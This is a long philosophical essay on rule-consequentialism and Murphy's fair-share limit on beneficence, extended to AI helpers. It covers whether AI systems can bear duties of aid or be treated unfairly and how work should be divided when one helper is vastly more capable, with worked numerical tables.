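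This reply is weaker when most people in the whole world give too little to the distant poor, because that could not happen in Hooker's imagined world, even as a local exception. He can still say that one general rule about helping is easier to teach than separate rules for shipwrecks and world poverty. Excessive idealisation remains one of the main objections to rule-consequentialism, and Hooker (2026) discusses it again in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*.

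### Fixed and variable acceptance rates

Michael Ridge argued in 2006 that Hooker's choice of 90 per cent is arbitrary, with no reason to prefer it to 89 or 75. Ridge also thinks that a code chosen for 90 per cent acceptance may fail at other levels. Trying to convert people to good moral rules may be arrogant and overzealous when nearly everyone already accepts them, but it may be a necessary evil, and even a duty, when only 60 per cent do. Hooker and Fletcher reply that Hooker's general rule about doing good already explains this duty, because it requires a person to spread better moral views when doing so would benefit others more than anything else that person could do, up to the usual limit on sacrifice.

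Ridge's alternative, variable-rate rule-utilitarianism, tests each code at every level of acceptance from 0 to 100 per cent and chooses the code with the highest average expected value. Hooker and Fletcher show how a single unusual result can distort this average. In their simplified example, code A is worth 100 units at 1, 50 and 100 per cent acceptance. Code B is worth −10 units at the two lower levels and 323 at 100 per cent. Ridge's theory chooses B because its average is 101 and A's is 100, although B is better only at 100 per cent acceptance, which society may never reach.

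Hooker and Fletcher's most important objection concerning the duty to aid is that the rules Ridge's method would probably select would be too demanding in a world like ours, where very few people accept strong duties of aid. Under these rules, each person would need to do only a little for strangers if nearly everyone accepted good rules, but the few who accepted them would have to make huge personal sacrifices if almost nobody else did.

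The prediction is plausible, although Ridge has not endorsed that exact list of rules and his theory also counts the burdens of internalising rules. At 1 per cent acceptance, only a few people bear the strain of living by a demanding rule, and each can relieve needs that nearly everyone else has ignored, so the benefit per helper is very high. Hooker's fixed rate keeps out the pressure to take up the slack left by others, and testing codes at low rates of acceptance restores some of it.

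Other philosophers have tried to avoid both an arbitrary percentage and a misleading average. Smith considers choosing the code that has the highest value at any single level of acceptance, since each generation can influence how widely the next accepts a code. Tobia, in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance*, objects that this code might do badly at every other level. Tobia proposes multiplying a code's expected value at each level by the probability that society will reach that level, then adding the results across all levels.

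Suppose the chance of reaching 100 per cent acceptance in Hooker and Fletcher's example is 5 per cent. Code B is then worth 0.05 × 323 − 0.95 × 10, or 6.65 units, and code A is still worth 100. Tobia's method therefore avoids the distortion, but it does not guarantee a modest duty to aid. If strong duties of aid are likely to remain unpopular, the method gives most of the weight to low acceptance levels, where demanding rules do the most good per helper.

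A rule that depends on what other people do can also lead to different results even when everyone follows it. Smith imagines three factories beside a river that stays healthy unless at least two of them discharge their waste into it. Each owner follows a rule to burn the waste if exactly one other factory is discharging, and otherwise to discharge it. All three owners follow this rule if they all discharge, which badly pollutes the river. They also all follow it if two burn and one discharges, which leaves the river healthy. A code that contains such a rule may therefore have no definite expected value. Hooker's aid rule largely avoids this problem because its limit depends on the helper's own total sacrifice, but his exception for free-riders may not avoid it.

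### Does training a model change the code?

Hooker writes about human beings, so applying his test to AI goes beyond anything he says. A clause he added in 2005, in a reply to the critics Richard Arneson and Alison McIntyre, makes this tempting. It excludes from the test generations born after any development that "significantly reduces the costs of internalising more complex or demanding codes". Hooker and Fletcher mention genetic engineering as an example. Suppose in 2300 a pill could make children extremely generous at no cost. Without the clause, these children would count as part of "each new generation", and the ease of teaching them could make today's duties more demanding for people who have no such pill.

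A developer's success in making a model generous gives no reason to raise the limit for people, because training a model does not make human children easier to teach. The next generation of infants will be as selfish as the last. The clause would apply to people only if AI made their own moral education much easier.

For the models themselves, training looks much more like the development Hooker had in mind. Parents must start again with every child, whereas a developer can train a model once and run many copies of it. A model also need not start out selfish, as an infant does. It may be able to follow a long code with many exceptions, or to apply the kind of exact threshold that Woollard thinks people would find hard to accept.

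The clause specifies whom to leave out when choosing the best code, but not which code applies to them. AI systems might have the same duties as people. Hooker and Fletcher report Hooker's assumption that at least the basic moral rules are the same for everyone. AI systems could instead have a separate code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some rule-consequentialists already allow different codes for different groups. It opposes letting the best code vary between 1960s Michigan and 1960s Mississippi, where existing racism would have made equality harder to teach. That is a good reason not to let prejudice shape morality, but it doesn't rule out a separate code for learners who differ from human children in much deeper ways.

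A model might instead count as part of "everyone" in Hooker's original test. This is doubtful if internalising a code requires guilt, resentment and a belief that these feelings are justified, since it is unsettled whether models have any of these. Including models could also let a code reach 90 per cent acceptance without any human accepting it. If there were eight billion people and 80 billion copies of AI models, for example, the copies would make up almost 91 per cent of the total. Requiring 90 per cent acceptance within each group would prevent this if people and AI systems counted as separate groups.

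If a separate code is appropriate, easier training could make it more demanding. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the demanding code was worth 5 units more than the simple one but took 6 units more to instil. If instilling it in a model took only 1 unit more, the demanding code would be better by 4 units overall.

However, the price of a training run is only part of the internalisation cost. A model can state a principle correctly, or follow it during tests, and still fail to act on it in an unfamiliar situation. A strong duty to help could also lead it to do harm, for example by sending someone's medical records to a clinic without their consent. Suppose the demanding code gains 5 units when the model applies it correctly and loses 20 when it doesn't. If *r* is the proportion of correct applications and the extra training costs 1 unit, the demanding code is better only if 5*r* − 20(1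 − *r*) > 1, so *r* must be above 84 per cent. If each failure lost 95 units, *r* would have to be above 96 per cent. Developers would also have to pay for tests to measure *r*, which adds to the internalisation cost.

Even if training were free and perfectly reliable, "maximise the good" would not be the best code for AI. Driver quotes Hooker's argument that people would stop trusting one another if they knew that everyone would kill or steal whenever it did the most good. People would have the same reason to distrust an AI system that followed this rule. A user could also exploit the disaster rule by inventing a disaster to get a system to break its other rules. The best code for AI might therefore require larger sacrifices than the human code but allow less freedom to break rules in an emergency.

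If an AI helper is only a tool, it has no moral code of its own, and the aid rule for humans applies to the people who use it. In the earlier case, where five complying owners pay a cent per answer, Murphy lets each owner stop after paying ten cents. Hooker's rule would require the five to pay for all 1,000 answers, or $2 per owner, unless they had already made significant sacrifices elsewhere.

An AI helper that is a duty-bearer might owe a great deal even under the human code. Hooker thinks that if someone can press one button to save fifty people from terrible pain or another to save forty-nine, and neither requires any sacrifice, it is wrong to save only forty-nine. As with Murphy's cap, a system that lost nothing by helping would never reach the limit. For a system that did lose something, whether it reached the limit would depend on whose sacrifices count towards the total. A copy that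 exists for one conversation would rarely give up enough to reach it, but if the total covers every copy of the model, tiny losses in a billion conversations could add up to a significant one.

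## Whether an AI helper can be treated unfairly

Hooker's limit on aid does not depend on fairness to helpers. Murphy's limit seems to, and many people who share his intuition would defend it with a short argument:

1. Under the optimising principle, compliers must do more when others do less.
2. It is unfair to compliers to demand more of them for that reason.
3. We should reject any principle that is unfair to compliers.
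4. So we should reject the optimising principle, along with every other principle whose demands rise in this way.

The opening premise is true, and not only of consequentialism. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, points out that it also holds for an ordinary duty to rescue people when the sacrifice isn't too great. If this duty could require at most $1,000 from a donor whose fair share is $100, other people's failure to give could raise what the donor owes tenfold. Hooker's aid rule works the same way. If the rest of the argument is sound, it therefore counts against most views on which strangers have a claim to our help.

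### Is the extra demand unfair?

Murphy has changed his mind about how far the word "unfair" fits the extra demand. In his 1993 article he denied that it applied at all. By 2000 he thought calling the demand unfair was "defensible", because his objection to it is closely related to fairness. But he still held that the demand isn't unfair in the standard sense, which concerns how a principle treats people compared with one another. The optimising principle would be unfair in that sense if, for example, it required only some people to end up worse off than they would be under full compliance, which it doesn't.

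Horton replies with the case of a prison warden who treats every prisoner alike but still unfairly. If fairness were only a matter of comparing how people are treated, accusing someone of treating everybody unfairly would make no sense, but the accusation does make sense.

I think Horton is right about the word. But if the objection is an ordinary one about fairness, the next premise becomes harder to defend.

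### Why unfairness may not cancel the duty

Considerations of fairness vary in strength and are often outweighed by something more important, but Murphy's compliance condition is never outweighed. Horton tests it with two passers-by, Jane and John, who come across two drowning children. Each should save one, but John refuses. Suppose each rescue ruins $20 worth of clothing. It is slightly unfair that Jane must lose another $20 because of John, but a child's life is at stake, so Horton concludes that she must save the second child. A much larger extra sacrifice might still be too unfair to demand.

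People in need have a complaint too. *Fair Shares and Others' Responsibilities* (2008), a blog post, accepts that people who do their share shouldn't have to suffer because of other people's moral failings, but adds that neither should those who need aid, who usually have far more to lose. Once others have failed to help, those who have done their share can either give somewhat more than they ideally should or leave people in need to suffer much more than they ideally should. An impartial and benevolent spectator would choose to give more.

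Murphy could answer that the non-compliers, not the complier, are responsible for this suffering, but an example from Kugelberg and Stemplowska makes that answer less convincing. Five people are in hospital because someone used a sick dog to infect them with rabies, and five others because they came across an infected dog. All ten deserve an equal chance of timely treatment. The doctors infected nobody, but they can't send the first five away on the grounds that the culprit ought to be treating them. Kugelberg and Stemplowska suggest that we may have to accept unfairness under partial compliance. They think unfairness is unlikely to block a duty of aid when the need is very serious and the burden of helping is small enough.

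A reader's comment on the blog post raises the harder case of how much ordinary Germans had to risk to help prevent the Holocaust. Under full compliance, Hitler would have abandoned the persecution and other Germans would have had to sacrifice almost nothing, so Murphy's cap for each of them would have been close to zero. Imagining full compliance only "from now on" doesn't help, because the persecutors would stop now. Murphy might try to count only other people's failures to give aid and leave the persecution in place in the imagined world, but anyone who followed a duty to promote the well-being of others would stop persecuting them.

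### Finley on burden dumping

Even if the extra burden is unfair, the unfairness may come from the people who chose not to help rather than from the principle. Kugelberg and Stemplowska compare two versions of a case with ten drowning children and ten adults on the shore. In one, nine of the adults walk away, and in the other, a fallen tree stops them from reaching the water. The tenth adult has the same work to do in both versions but has been treated unfairly only in the first, because the others chose to leave.

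Finley concludes that the unfairness comes from the non-compliers, whom he calls burden dumpers. They wrong the people they should have rescued, and they treat compliers unfairly by leaving them extra work. Compliers still have a duty to do at least some of that work, but they have a complaint against the people who left it to them. Finley does not say how much of it they must do.

One worry about such a duty is that it excuses people who don't comply. Finley replies that "expecting" something of people can mean either predicting that they will do it or holding that they ought to. People who comply must respond to what others will probably do, but those who don't are still responsible for what they ought to have done. Suppose three children are drowning, and one swimmer can save two of them as easily as a weaker swimmer can save one. The stronger swimmer does nothing. The weaker one saves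 two children with tremendous effort, and the third drowns. On Finley's view, only the stronger swimmer has wronged the third child. The stronger swimmer has also wronged the second child, who survived because the weaker swimmer made the rescue instead.

Blame is harder to assign when no single non-helper could have reduced the helper's burden by helping. Finley imagines himself and two equally good swimmers, Jones and Smith, faced with six drowning children. Each swimmer can save two children easily but can't save more than three. Finley saves two, sees that Jones and Smith won't help, and saves a third before the other three drown. Jones then says that if he had helped and Smith still hadn't, he and Finley would have saved three children each. Finley would have made three rescues either way, so Jones has added nothing to Finley's burden. Smith can say the same.

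Finley's answer begins with an analogy to voting. Someone who votes for the winner of a landslide contributes to the victory, although the candidate would have won without that vote. In the same way, Jones and Smith both contribute to Finley's extra burden. But contributing to a bad result isn't enough for blame, since a person might have had no fair opportunity to act differently. Jones could say that acting alone would not have spared Finley the third rescue.

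Finley imagines that he has been poisoned, and that Jones and Smith each hold one of the two ingredients of the antidote. If Jones offers one and Smith withholds the other, only Smith is to blame for the death. If both refuse, both are to blame, although neither could have saved him alone. Blame depends on whether each was willing to do their part. At the pond, Jones could have shown that willingness by saving two children. Finley therefore holds that people share the blame for dumping a burden if their culpable failure, together with similar failures by others, is enough to leave those who comply with more than their fair share.

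This account also covers cases in which helpers can choose whom to help. After a migrant ship sank off Lampedusa in 2013, Italy ran a naval rescue programme and asked the rest of the European Union to help with the cost. In Finley's simplified version, Italy has a complaint against France if France rescues nobody. If France instead does its full share in Bulgaria's rescue effort, Italy has no complaint, even though it has just as much to do as before. So France owes Italy a fair contribution to the rescue work as a whole.

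Murphy could object that Jones and Smith can burden Finley only because morality tells him to make a third rescue. If his duty stopped at two, their failure wouldn't burden him. That is true, but a duty to help the victims of an assault also allows an attacker to burden passers-by, and we blame the attacker for that, not the duty. A more serious weakness is that a complaint may be worth very little to a complier who never gets anything back. Finley is inclined to agree with the philosopher Anja Karnein that the unfairness counts against non-compliers, for example when deciding what compensation they owe, and doesn't reduce the complier's duty. Horton thinks it can reduce the duty if the extra burden is great enough.

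### Who bears the cost of an AI system's aid

Murphy, Horton and Finley don't discuss AI helpers, so applying their arguments to one goes beyond what they wrote. A complaint about extra work is justified only if the work makes someone worse off. That could be the AI system or the people who pay for it, but it's also possible that nobody is worse off.

Nobody knows whether any AI system has interests, and *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that even the claim that systems without feelings have none depends on a contested theory of welfare. If a system does have interests and owes aid, Murphy's cap applies to it as it would to a person, so it doesn't have to give up more well-being than it would under full compliance.

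That loss might have little to do with the effort of answering questions. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) argues that, if a broadly Aristotelian ethics is correct, highly intelligent agents can flourish only if they can pursue complex projects of their own. An AI system built to be subordinate would then have a worse life. But it would have that complaint even if everyone else did their share, and the fairness argument covers only the extra loss caused by those who don't. A system that would otherwise have been doing another assigned task might lose nothing extra.

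Designers could try to avoid treating an AI helper unfairly by not giving it projects of its own. Grau (2010), in *There is no 'I' in 'Robot'*, thinks utilitarianism faces a powerful objection because it threatens the projects and commitments that give a person's life meaning. He doubts that the objection carries much weight for robots, because their creators largely decide whether they have such projects. He adds that it may be wrong to give a robot projects and then require it to subordinate them to the general good. If so, the robot's main complaint would be against its creator, and capping how much aid the robot must give would not remove that complaint.

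The cap also depends on how many subjects a system contains, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) identifies as an ethically important question about conscious AI. Suppose two companies' models each owe 500 answers, and each model runs as 100 copies that give five answers apiece. One company switches its model off, and the other could respond by starting 100 more copies that also give five answers each. This would double the second model's work if the whole model is one subject, but if each copy is a separate subject, none would do more than five answers' work. Murphy's test compares an agent's position with the one it would have had under full compliance, so it gives no result for the new copies considered separately, because they would not have existed under full compliance.

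A burden is easier to identify when people or companies pay for the aid. Suppose a million people each need one answer, ten equally wealthy companies owe the aid, and each answer costs a company one cent in computing and electricity. If all ten comply, each gives 100,000 answers and spends $1,000. If only two comply, answering everyone would cost them $5,000 each. Murphy's cap applies to the companies, not their models, so both may stop at $1,000, which would leave 800,000 people without an answer.

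The cap rises if free answers displace work that the company could have sold. If each answer also costs the company two cents in lost income, its share under full compliance is still 100,000 answers, but the cap is now $3,000. Other people's losses don't count towards the cap, because they aren't sacrifices by the company. Free answers might take business from people who fill in forms for a living, and the extra demand for electricity might raise neighbours' bills. These losses affect how much good the aid does, and may give people separate complaints.

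A company might also pass the cost on. If it has 1,000 customers and raises its prices to cover the aid, each pays $5 instead of $1, and the company may give up nothing. It would then never reach the cap on its own sacrifice, so the cap would never allow it to stop giving aid. Customers who already do their fair share of aid could complain about the extra $4, but those who give nothing would only be paying part of what they owe. Whether the company has a complaint of its own depends partly on whether organisations can have claims of fairness. Finley (2021) argues in *The Principle of Fairness and Natural Duties* that the principle against free-riding applies to some artificial agents, by which he means bodies such as governments and corporations.

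Finley's approach works particularly well when the burden is money, because non-compliers can pay it back. In the one-cent example, the two compliers spend an extra $8,000 between them if they answer everyone, and the eight non-compliers save the same amount, $1,000 each. If the non-compliers later hand it over, all million people get their answers and no company ends up paying more than its fair share. Non-compliers could not so easily return the years that a person had spent doing their share of the work.

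It is also possible that no one bears a significant burden. If giving another answer requires no sacrifice, the demand for answers can rise without being unfair to anyone, and Murphy's cap, which limits only sacrifice, never takes effect. The people who did nothing may still have acted wrongly. On Finley's view, a child has a complaint against a potential rescuer who stood idle, even if someone else saved the child.

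Under Murphy's cap, a company that had spent its $1,000 could refuse to spend one more cent on an answer that would save a life. Horton's version avoids this result, so it is better for AI.

### Whether a machine can do more than its duty

Compliers who have reached Murphy's cap may do more, but Pengelly (2023), in *The possibilities of machine morality*, doubts that going beyond duty extends easily to machines. What people can reasonably expect of one another depends on human limits, which machines don't share. Going beyond duty would therefore need a very different justification for a machine, if it is possible at all.

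The usual connection between supererogation and sacrifice supports that doubt. Dale (2013) describes the view that some supererogatory acts would be duties if they didn't require a significant sacrifice. A soldier who gives his life to save his friends does more than he has to, but he would have been required to save them if he could have done it without harm to himself. Benn (2017) goes further in *Supererogation, Optionality and Cost*, defining the bare minimum as whichever permissible act requires the least sacrifice from the agent. Going beyond duty then means doing something permissible that requires a greater sacrifice, or at least risks one. If nothing a machine does requires any sacrifice from it, all its permissible acts are equal in this respect, so it can never do more than the bare minimum.

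Benn measures cost against the other things an agent was permitted to do. Someone who finds £20, and may keep it, bears a cost by giving £10 to charity, even though they are still £10 better off than before. An AI system with interests could therefore enjoy helping and still go beyond its duty, provided it would have enjoyed some other permissible activity more. If a company pays for the aid, and spends $5,000 when Murphy's cap is $1,000, the company rather than its model has gone beyond its duty.

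Some philosophers deny that a supererogatory act must involve a sacrifice by the agent. If they are right, even a machine that loses nothing by helping might do more than it owes. But the limit on its duty would have to come from something other than its own sacrifice, such as the wishes of people who would rather do some things for themselves.

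## How big a fair share is when abilities differ greatly

Under Murphy's cap, a helper never owes more than a fair share, so the limit depends on how large that share is. In the earlier examples, the helpers were equally able, and a fair share was the need divided by the number of helpers. That division makes much less sense when one helper is an AI system that can do thousands of times as much as any person. Perhaps the AI system should meet as many needs as each of the others, go to as much trouble as they do, or take on everything it can do more easily than they can.

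### Four rules for dividing the work

There are at least four ways to set the shares:

- *Equal contributions*: every helper meets the same number of needs, whatever that costs them.
- *Equal sacrifice*: every helper gives up the same amount of well-being, so a helper who finds the work easier does more of it.
- *Proportion to ability*: a helper who is twice as able meets twice as many needs.
- *Lowest total cost*: the helpers divide the needs in whichever way makes the sum of their sacrifices smallest, however unevenly those sacrifices fall.

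When abilities differ only a little, the last three rules may give the same answer. In Finley's case of three drowning children and two swimmers, one twice as able as the other, the stronger swimmer should save two. This division is proportional to their abilities and takes the same effort from both. It can also minimize the total burden. Suppose saving *x* children imposes a burden of *x*²/2 on the weaker swimmer and *x*²/8 on the stronger one. The total burden is then 1 unit if the stronger swimmer saves two children and the weaker saves one, but 1.125 if the stronger swimmer saves all three.

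### Eleven thousand needs

Suppose 11,000 people each have one need, and 1,000 humans and one AI owe them aid. A human who meets *x* needs loses *x*²/2 units of well-being, while the AI loses *x*²/20,000, a ten-thousandth as much. Each further need takes more from a helper than the last, as when someone gives up first an idle evening and then a night's sleep. Suppose also that the AI itself bears its losses, and that each person helped gains 100 units, far more than any helper in the example loses by meeting one more need.

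Let *h* be the number of needs each human meets and *a* the number the AI meets. The humans and the AI together meet every need when 1,000*h* + *a* = 11,000.

Suppose 1,000 humans and one AI share the work of meeting 11,000 needs. Each human meets *h* needs at a sacrifice of *h*²/2, and the AI meets *a* needs at a sacrifice of *a*²/20,000. Under equal contributions, *h* = *a*, so each helper meets 11,000/1,001 needs, or about 11. Under equal sacrifice, *h*²/2 = *a*²/20,000, so *a* = 100*h*. Each human then meets 10 needs and the AI meets 1,000. Total sacrifice is lowest when the next need would require the same sacrifice from every helper, because moving a need from one helper to another would no longer reduce the total. The next need requires a sacrifice of about *h* from a human and about *a*/10,000 from the AI, so *a* = 10,000*h*. Each human then meets one need and the AI meets 10,000.

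| Rule | Needs met by each human | Needs met by the AI | Cost to each human | Cost to the AI | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | about 11 | about 11 | 60.4 | 0.006 | 60,379 |
| Equal sacrifice | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50,050 |
| Lowest total cost | 1 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 5,500 |

The cheapest division costs about a ninth as much as equal sacrifice, but the AI gives up 10,000 times as much as each human.

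Proportion to ability has no row because the result depends on how we measure ability. If we measure it by how many needs each can meet for the same sacrifice, the AI's ability is 100 times a human's, and proportional shares are the same as under equal sacrifice. If we measure it by how many needs each can meet before the next one takes a whole unit of sacrifice, the AI can meet 10,000 and a human can meet one, and proportional shares are the ones that minimize total sacrifice. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Beneficence*, describe a duty to contribute substantially relative to one's ability. Among people that standard is reasonably clear, but for the AI it could mean meeting 1,000 needs or 10,000.

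### Which rule Murphy's principle implies

Murphy's baseline is full compliance with the optimising principle, under which the helpers would together do whatever produced the most well-being, including their own. All the divisions in the table meet every need, so the best is the one with the smallest total burden on the helpers. Murphy's cap is therefore 5,000 units for the AI, enough to meet 10,000 needs, and half a unit for each human.

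Horton notes that Murphy argues for this measure of fair shares in chapter 6 of his book, but some others present Murphy as more egalitarian. Mulgan calculates the required sacrifice by dividing the total good to be done by the number of agents available to do it, which works well enough when the agents are alike. DiGiovanni quotes Murphy's remark that, for the effects of compliance, "formal fairness and fairness as equality coincide", and concludes that departures from equality are rarely justified.

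But formal fairness also lets a doctor do more than an accountant in an epidemic, because more gets done that way. Treating equality as a tie-breaker fits the principle better. In the earlier case of 100 helpers and 1,000 rescues at $50 each, every division costs $50,000 in total, so there is no reason to depart from ten rescues each. In the AI case, equalising the sacrifices would lose 44,550 units of well-being. Even DiGiovanni supposes that Murphy would require far more of a billionaire than of a retail worker.

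If the aim were only to meet needs, the divisions would be tied again, because they all do that equally well. We would then choose between them by equality, and if that meant equal sacrifice, the AI's share would fall from 10,000 to 1,000. So the size of the AI's share depends heavily on Murphy's assumption that beneficence includes the well-being of the helpers.

His full principle also refers to "weighted" well-being, which lets some people's losses count for more than others'. If the AI's losses counted double, perhaps because it would end up so much worse off than anyone else, the best division would still have it meet about 9,167 needs, which is five-sixths of the work.

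### When some helpers do nothing

Suppose either that the AI does exactly its share and all the humans do nothing, or that all the humans do their shares and the AI does nothing.

| Rule | Needs unmet if every human does nothing | Needs unmet if the AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | 10,989 | 11 |
| Equal sacrifice | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Lowest total cost | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With a helper this able, the rule for setting shares matters more than the cap. The cap is the same in every row, since each complier stops after doing a fair share, but the number of people left without help when the humans do nothing ranges from 1,000 to 10,989. Starting from Murphy's baseline, lifting the cap would help at most another 1,000 people, while keeping it and switching to equal sacrifice would leave another 9,000 without help.

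The rule also determines how serious the complaint about doing other people's share appears. Meeting all 11,000 needs alone would cost the AI 6,050 units whichever rule is used. That is 21 per cent more than its share under the lowest-total-cost rule, but 121 times its share under equal sacrifice and about a million times its share under equal contributions.

The division with the lowest total burden leaves the most needs unmet if the AI refuses to help. Each human may then stop after meeting one need, at a burden of half a unit, although the thousand humans could meet every need at a burden of 60.5 units each. Strangely, the humans would owe more if the AI had broken down instead. A broken system can't help, so full compliance would then require each human to meet 11 needs. The same people need help in both cases, but Murphy insists on treating a refusal differently from a natural obstacle.

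### What happens as the AI's costs fall

AI systems may become cheaper to run and better at helping. The next table changes the AI's cost of meeting *x* needs but keeps the 11,000 needs and 1,000 humans.

| Cost to the AI of meeting *x* needs | AI's share: equal sacrifice | AI's cost: equal sacrifice | AI's share: lowest total cost | AI's cost: lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*²/2,000 | 337 | 57 | 5,500 | 15,125 |
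| *x*²/20,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| *x*²/2,000,000 | 5,500 | 15 | 10,989 | 60 |
| *x*²/200,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | almost 11,000 | 0.6 |

As the AI's costs approach zero, its share approaches the whole task under both rules, even if everyone complies. The humans' shares are then so small that it makes little difference whether the AI must take up the slack when they neglect them. The AI's share grows much more slowly under equal sacrifice. In the third row, the thousand humans still have 5,500 needs to meet between them under that rule, compared with 11 under the lowest total cost.

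Under equal contributions, the AI's share would stay at about 11 needs even if it could meet all 11,000 without any sacrifice. Murphy's own principle would still require it to meet every need in that case.

### Real schemes that weight burdens by capacity

Governments and donors already divide some large burdens according to capacity. The United Nations target for foreign aid is 0.7 per cent of national income, so a country with ten times the income should give ten times as much. *Duty to Give* (Singer 2013), a copy of a much older text, reports early compliance with the target. Oil-exporting countries gave 2.1 per cent on average, and the only other countries to have reached the target were Sweden, the Netherlands and Norway. Britain gave 0.38 per cent.

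A flat percentage takes more money from the rich but may still reduce their well-being less, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who has plenty. Singer's sliding scale, published in *The Life You Can Save* (2009), partly corrects for this. It starts at about 1 per cent of a modest income, reaches 5 per cent at around $105,000, and rises in steps to a third of anything above $10.7 million. Someone earning $120,000 would give $6,000, and someone earning $20 million would give about $5.6 million. The second income is 167 times as large as the first, and the gift is more than 900 times as large. The richer donor still has over $14 million left, so the sacrifice may well be smaller. Raising the same amount with the least total loss of well-being would mean taking it from the highest incomes first.

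In climate policy, the UN's 1992 framework convention refers to countries' "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The European Union applies a similar idea to emissions from sources such as road transport, buildings and farming, which each member must cut by between 10 and 50 per cent from 2005 levels by 2030. The targets depend mainly on income per person, so richer countries generally cut more, but those countries' targets are also adjusted for how cheaply each can make cuts, to keep the total cost down.

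The EU's 2024 asylum rules base each country's share of support for the members under most pressure equally on its population and the size of its economy. A country with 10 per cent of the EU's population and 20 per cent of its economic output would have a share of 15 per cent. Countries may pay instead of taking people in. Similarly, the emissions rules allow countries to sell each other part of their allocations.

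Payments like these let one party do the work while others share the loss. In the AI example, the AI could meet the 10,000 needs that fall to it, and the humans could then make up part of its loss, so that each of the 1,001 helpers ended up about 5.5 units worse off. That is about a ninth of the 50 units each would lose under equal sacrifice without compensation. Governments can do this because their costs are largely in money. People who pay an AI system's bills could also be compensated this way, but nobody knows how to transfer well-being to the system itself.

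None of these schemes puts nearly all of a burden on one member, partly because countries' capacities don't differ ten thousandfold. The schemes also don't depend on capacity alone. Rich countries have larger climate duties partly because of their past emissions, whereas an AI helper may not have caused any of the needs it could meet.

### Does being able to do more mean owing more?

According to Finley, how many people a rescuer must save depends on the rescuer's ability, the extent of the need, how much the rescuer can reasonably be required to sacrifice in total, and how much of the need others can be expected to meet. A sceptic might accept ability only as an upper limit. Nobody has a duty to save more people than they can, but it doesn't follow that someone who can save more must do so.

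If ability had no effect on shares, each human would lose 60 units so that the AI could stop after losing 0.006. It is hard to see why that would be fair to the humans. Choosing between equal sacrifice and the smallest total loss is harder. The answer depends on whether we add up complaints or compare them one at a time.

Moving from equal sacrifice to the division with the smallest total burden spares each human 49.5 units and adds 4,950 to the AI's burden. The humans' combined gain is ten times the AI's loss, but the AI's individual complaint is 100 times as large as any human's. People who think that many small burdens can outweigh a large one should prefer the smallest total, in line with Murphy's principle. People who disagree have a reason to prefer equal sacrifice, although it makes a thousand helpers worse off to protect the AI.

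Lambeth's own test for demands supports both sides. He thinks a principle should not lower someone's well-being for something that does little good in comparison. A person, however well off, has no duty to walk a friend's dog just so the friend can keep watching television. Suppose the AI has met 9,000 needs and each human is due to meet two. If the AI takes over another 1,000, it loses 950 units and spares each human 1.5 units. Each human's saving is small compared with the AI's loss, a bit like the friend's gain from the dog walk, but the total saving of 1,500 units is larger than that loss.

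### Whether the able pay a penalty

A related worry is that greater ability leaves a helper worse off, which can happen under the rule that minimizes total loss. An AI no more able than a human would lose about 60 units, but one that loses only *x*²/2,000 units by meeting *x* needs would lose 15,125. The AI's loss peaks there, when it is as productive as all the humans together, and falls as its abilities grow further. Under equal sacrifice, extra ability always reduces the helper's loss, because its extra work leaves less for everyone to do. The first rule, unlike the second, would therefore give people a reason to avoid developing a skill.

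Political philosophers have a similar argument about talented workers. Marshall, in *Bringing About Equality*, defends a claim by G. A. Cohen (not the L. Jonathan Cohen who defended fair shares) that people could freely take the jobs in which they are most productive and accept an egalitarian wage. One objection is that justice can't plausibly require this much. Marshall replies that, if justice concerns people's access to advantages in general, working where one is most productive is usually in one's own interest. Another objection is that anyone who supports taxing people to promote equality should also accept assigning them jobs by law. Marshall thinks there are several ways to distinguish the two.

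The first reply does not help the AI in the example, which loses 5,000 units and gets nothing back. The reply would be stronger if the humans compensated the AI. The worry about penalties also depends on the helper having something better to do, but an AI that was built to help people has not given up another career to do so.

### Sacrifice without a life to lead

Dividing aid so that everyone sacrifices equally, or so that the total burden is as small as possible, requires a way to compare the burden of helping on an AI with the burden on a person. Energize's *Responding to Need* defines a significant sacrifice as voluntarily reducing one's overall good for someone else's sake. Overall good here means self-fulfilment, which is developing one's talents to achieve a happy and meaningful life. On this definition, a system with no life of its own can't make a significant sacrifice, however much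 work it does.

If everyone must sacrifice equally and the AI's sacrifice is always zero, the humans' sacrifices must be zero too, so the AI must meet all 11,000 needs. Minimizing the total sacrifice gives the same answer. If the AI could meet only 4,000 needs, each human would have to meet seven and lose 24.5 units. The sacrifices would then be unequal, but the humans would have no complaint against an AI that was already doing everything it could.

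Anyone unsure whether an AI can lose anything might prefer to measure ability by output, which avoids that question. Suppose a human can meet 20 needs a day and the AI 200,000. Shares in proportion to output would again be one need for each human and 10,000 for the AI. But if the AI loses nothing by helping, each human would give up half a unit of well-being to meet a need that the AI could have met without any loss.

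## Whether AI systems count among those who owe aid

A fair share depends on how many agents owe aid and on what each can do. Mulgan thinks this counts against fair shares altogether. His "wrong facts" objection is that Murphy's principle makes a donor's duty depend on numbers that don't affect what her gift achieves.

### Mary's changing share

DiGiovanni sets out two groups of cases from Mulgan, calling the donor Mary. In the first, the number of affluent people stays the same while 1 million, 50 million or 2,500 million people are starving. If there are a million affluent people, including Mary, and relieving each starving person costs $100, her share is $100, $5,000 or $250,000, respectively. In the second, the number of starving people stays the same while the developed world contains 1 million, 50 million or 2,500 million people. If 2,500 million people are starving, her share is $250,000,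 $5,000 or $100. Each $100 she gives relieves one person in every case, but the amount she owes varies 2,500-fold.

Murphy can reply that these facts matter if fairness matters. Each diner's share of a bill depends on how many people are at the table, even though £10 buys the same food however many there are. DiGiovanni concludes that the objection can't refute Murphy on its own, because the numbers are irrelevant only if Murphy is wrong about fairness.

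The objection also has a practical side. DiGiovanni thinks donors need only a rough estimate, not precise figures. But the time spent making that estimate is also a sacrifice. If Mary's share is $100, her time is worth $20 an hour and she spends five hours working out what she owes, she owes nothing more. Rahul Kumar's review of Mulgan's book also discusses the worry that people can't plan their lives if their duties depend too closely on the facts.

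### A million new helpers

In Mulgan's example, the developed world grows because of rapid economic progress in China. Software can multiply much faster. Mulgan and Murphy don't discuss AI, so what follows extends their dispute to AI systems.

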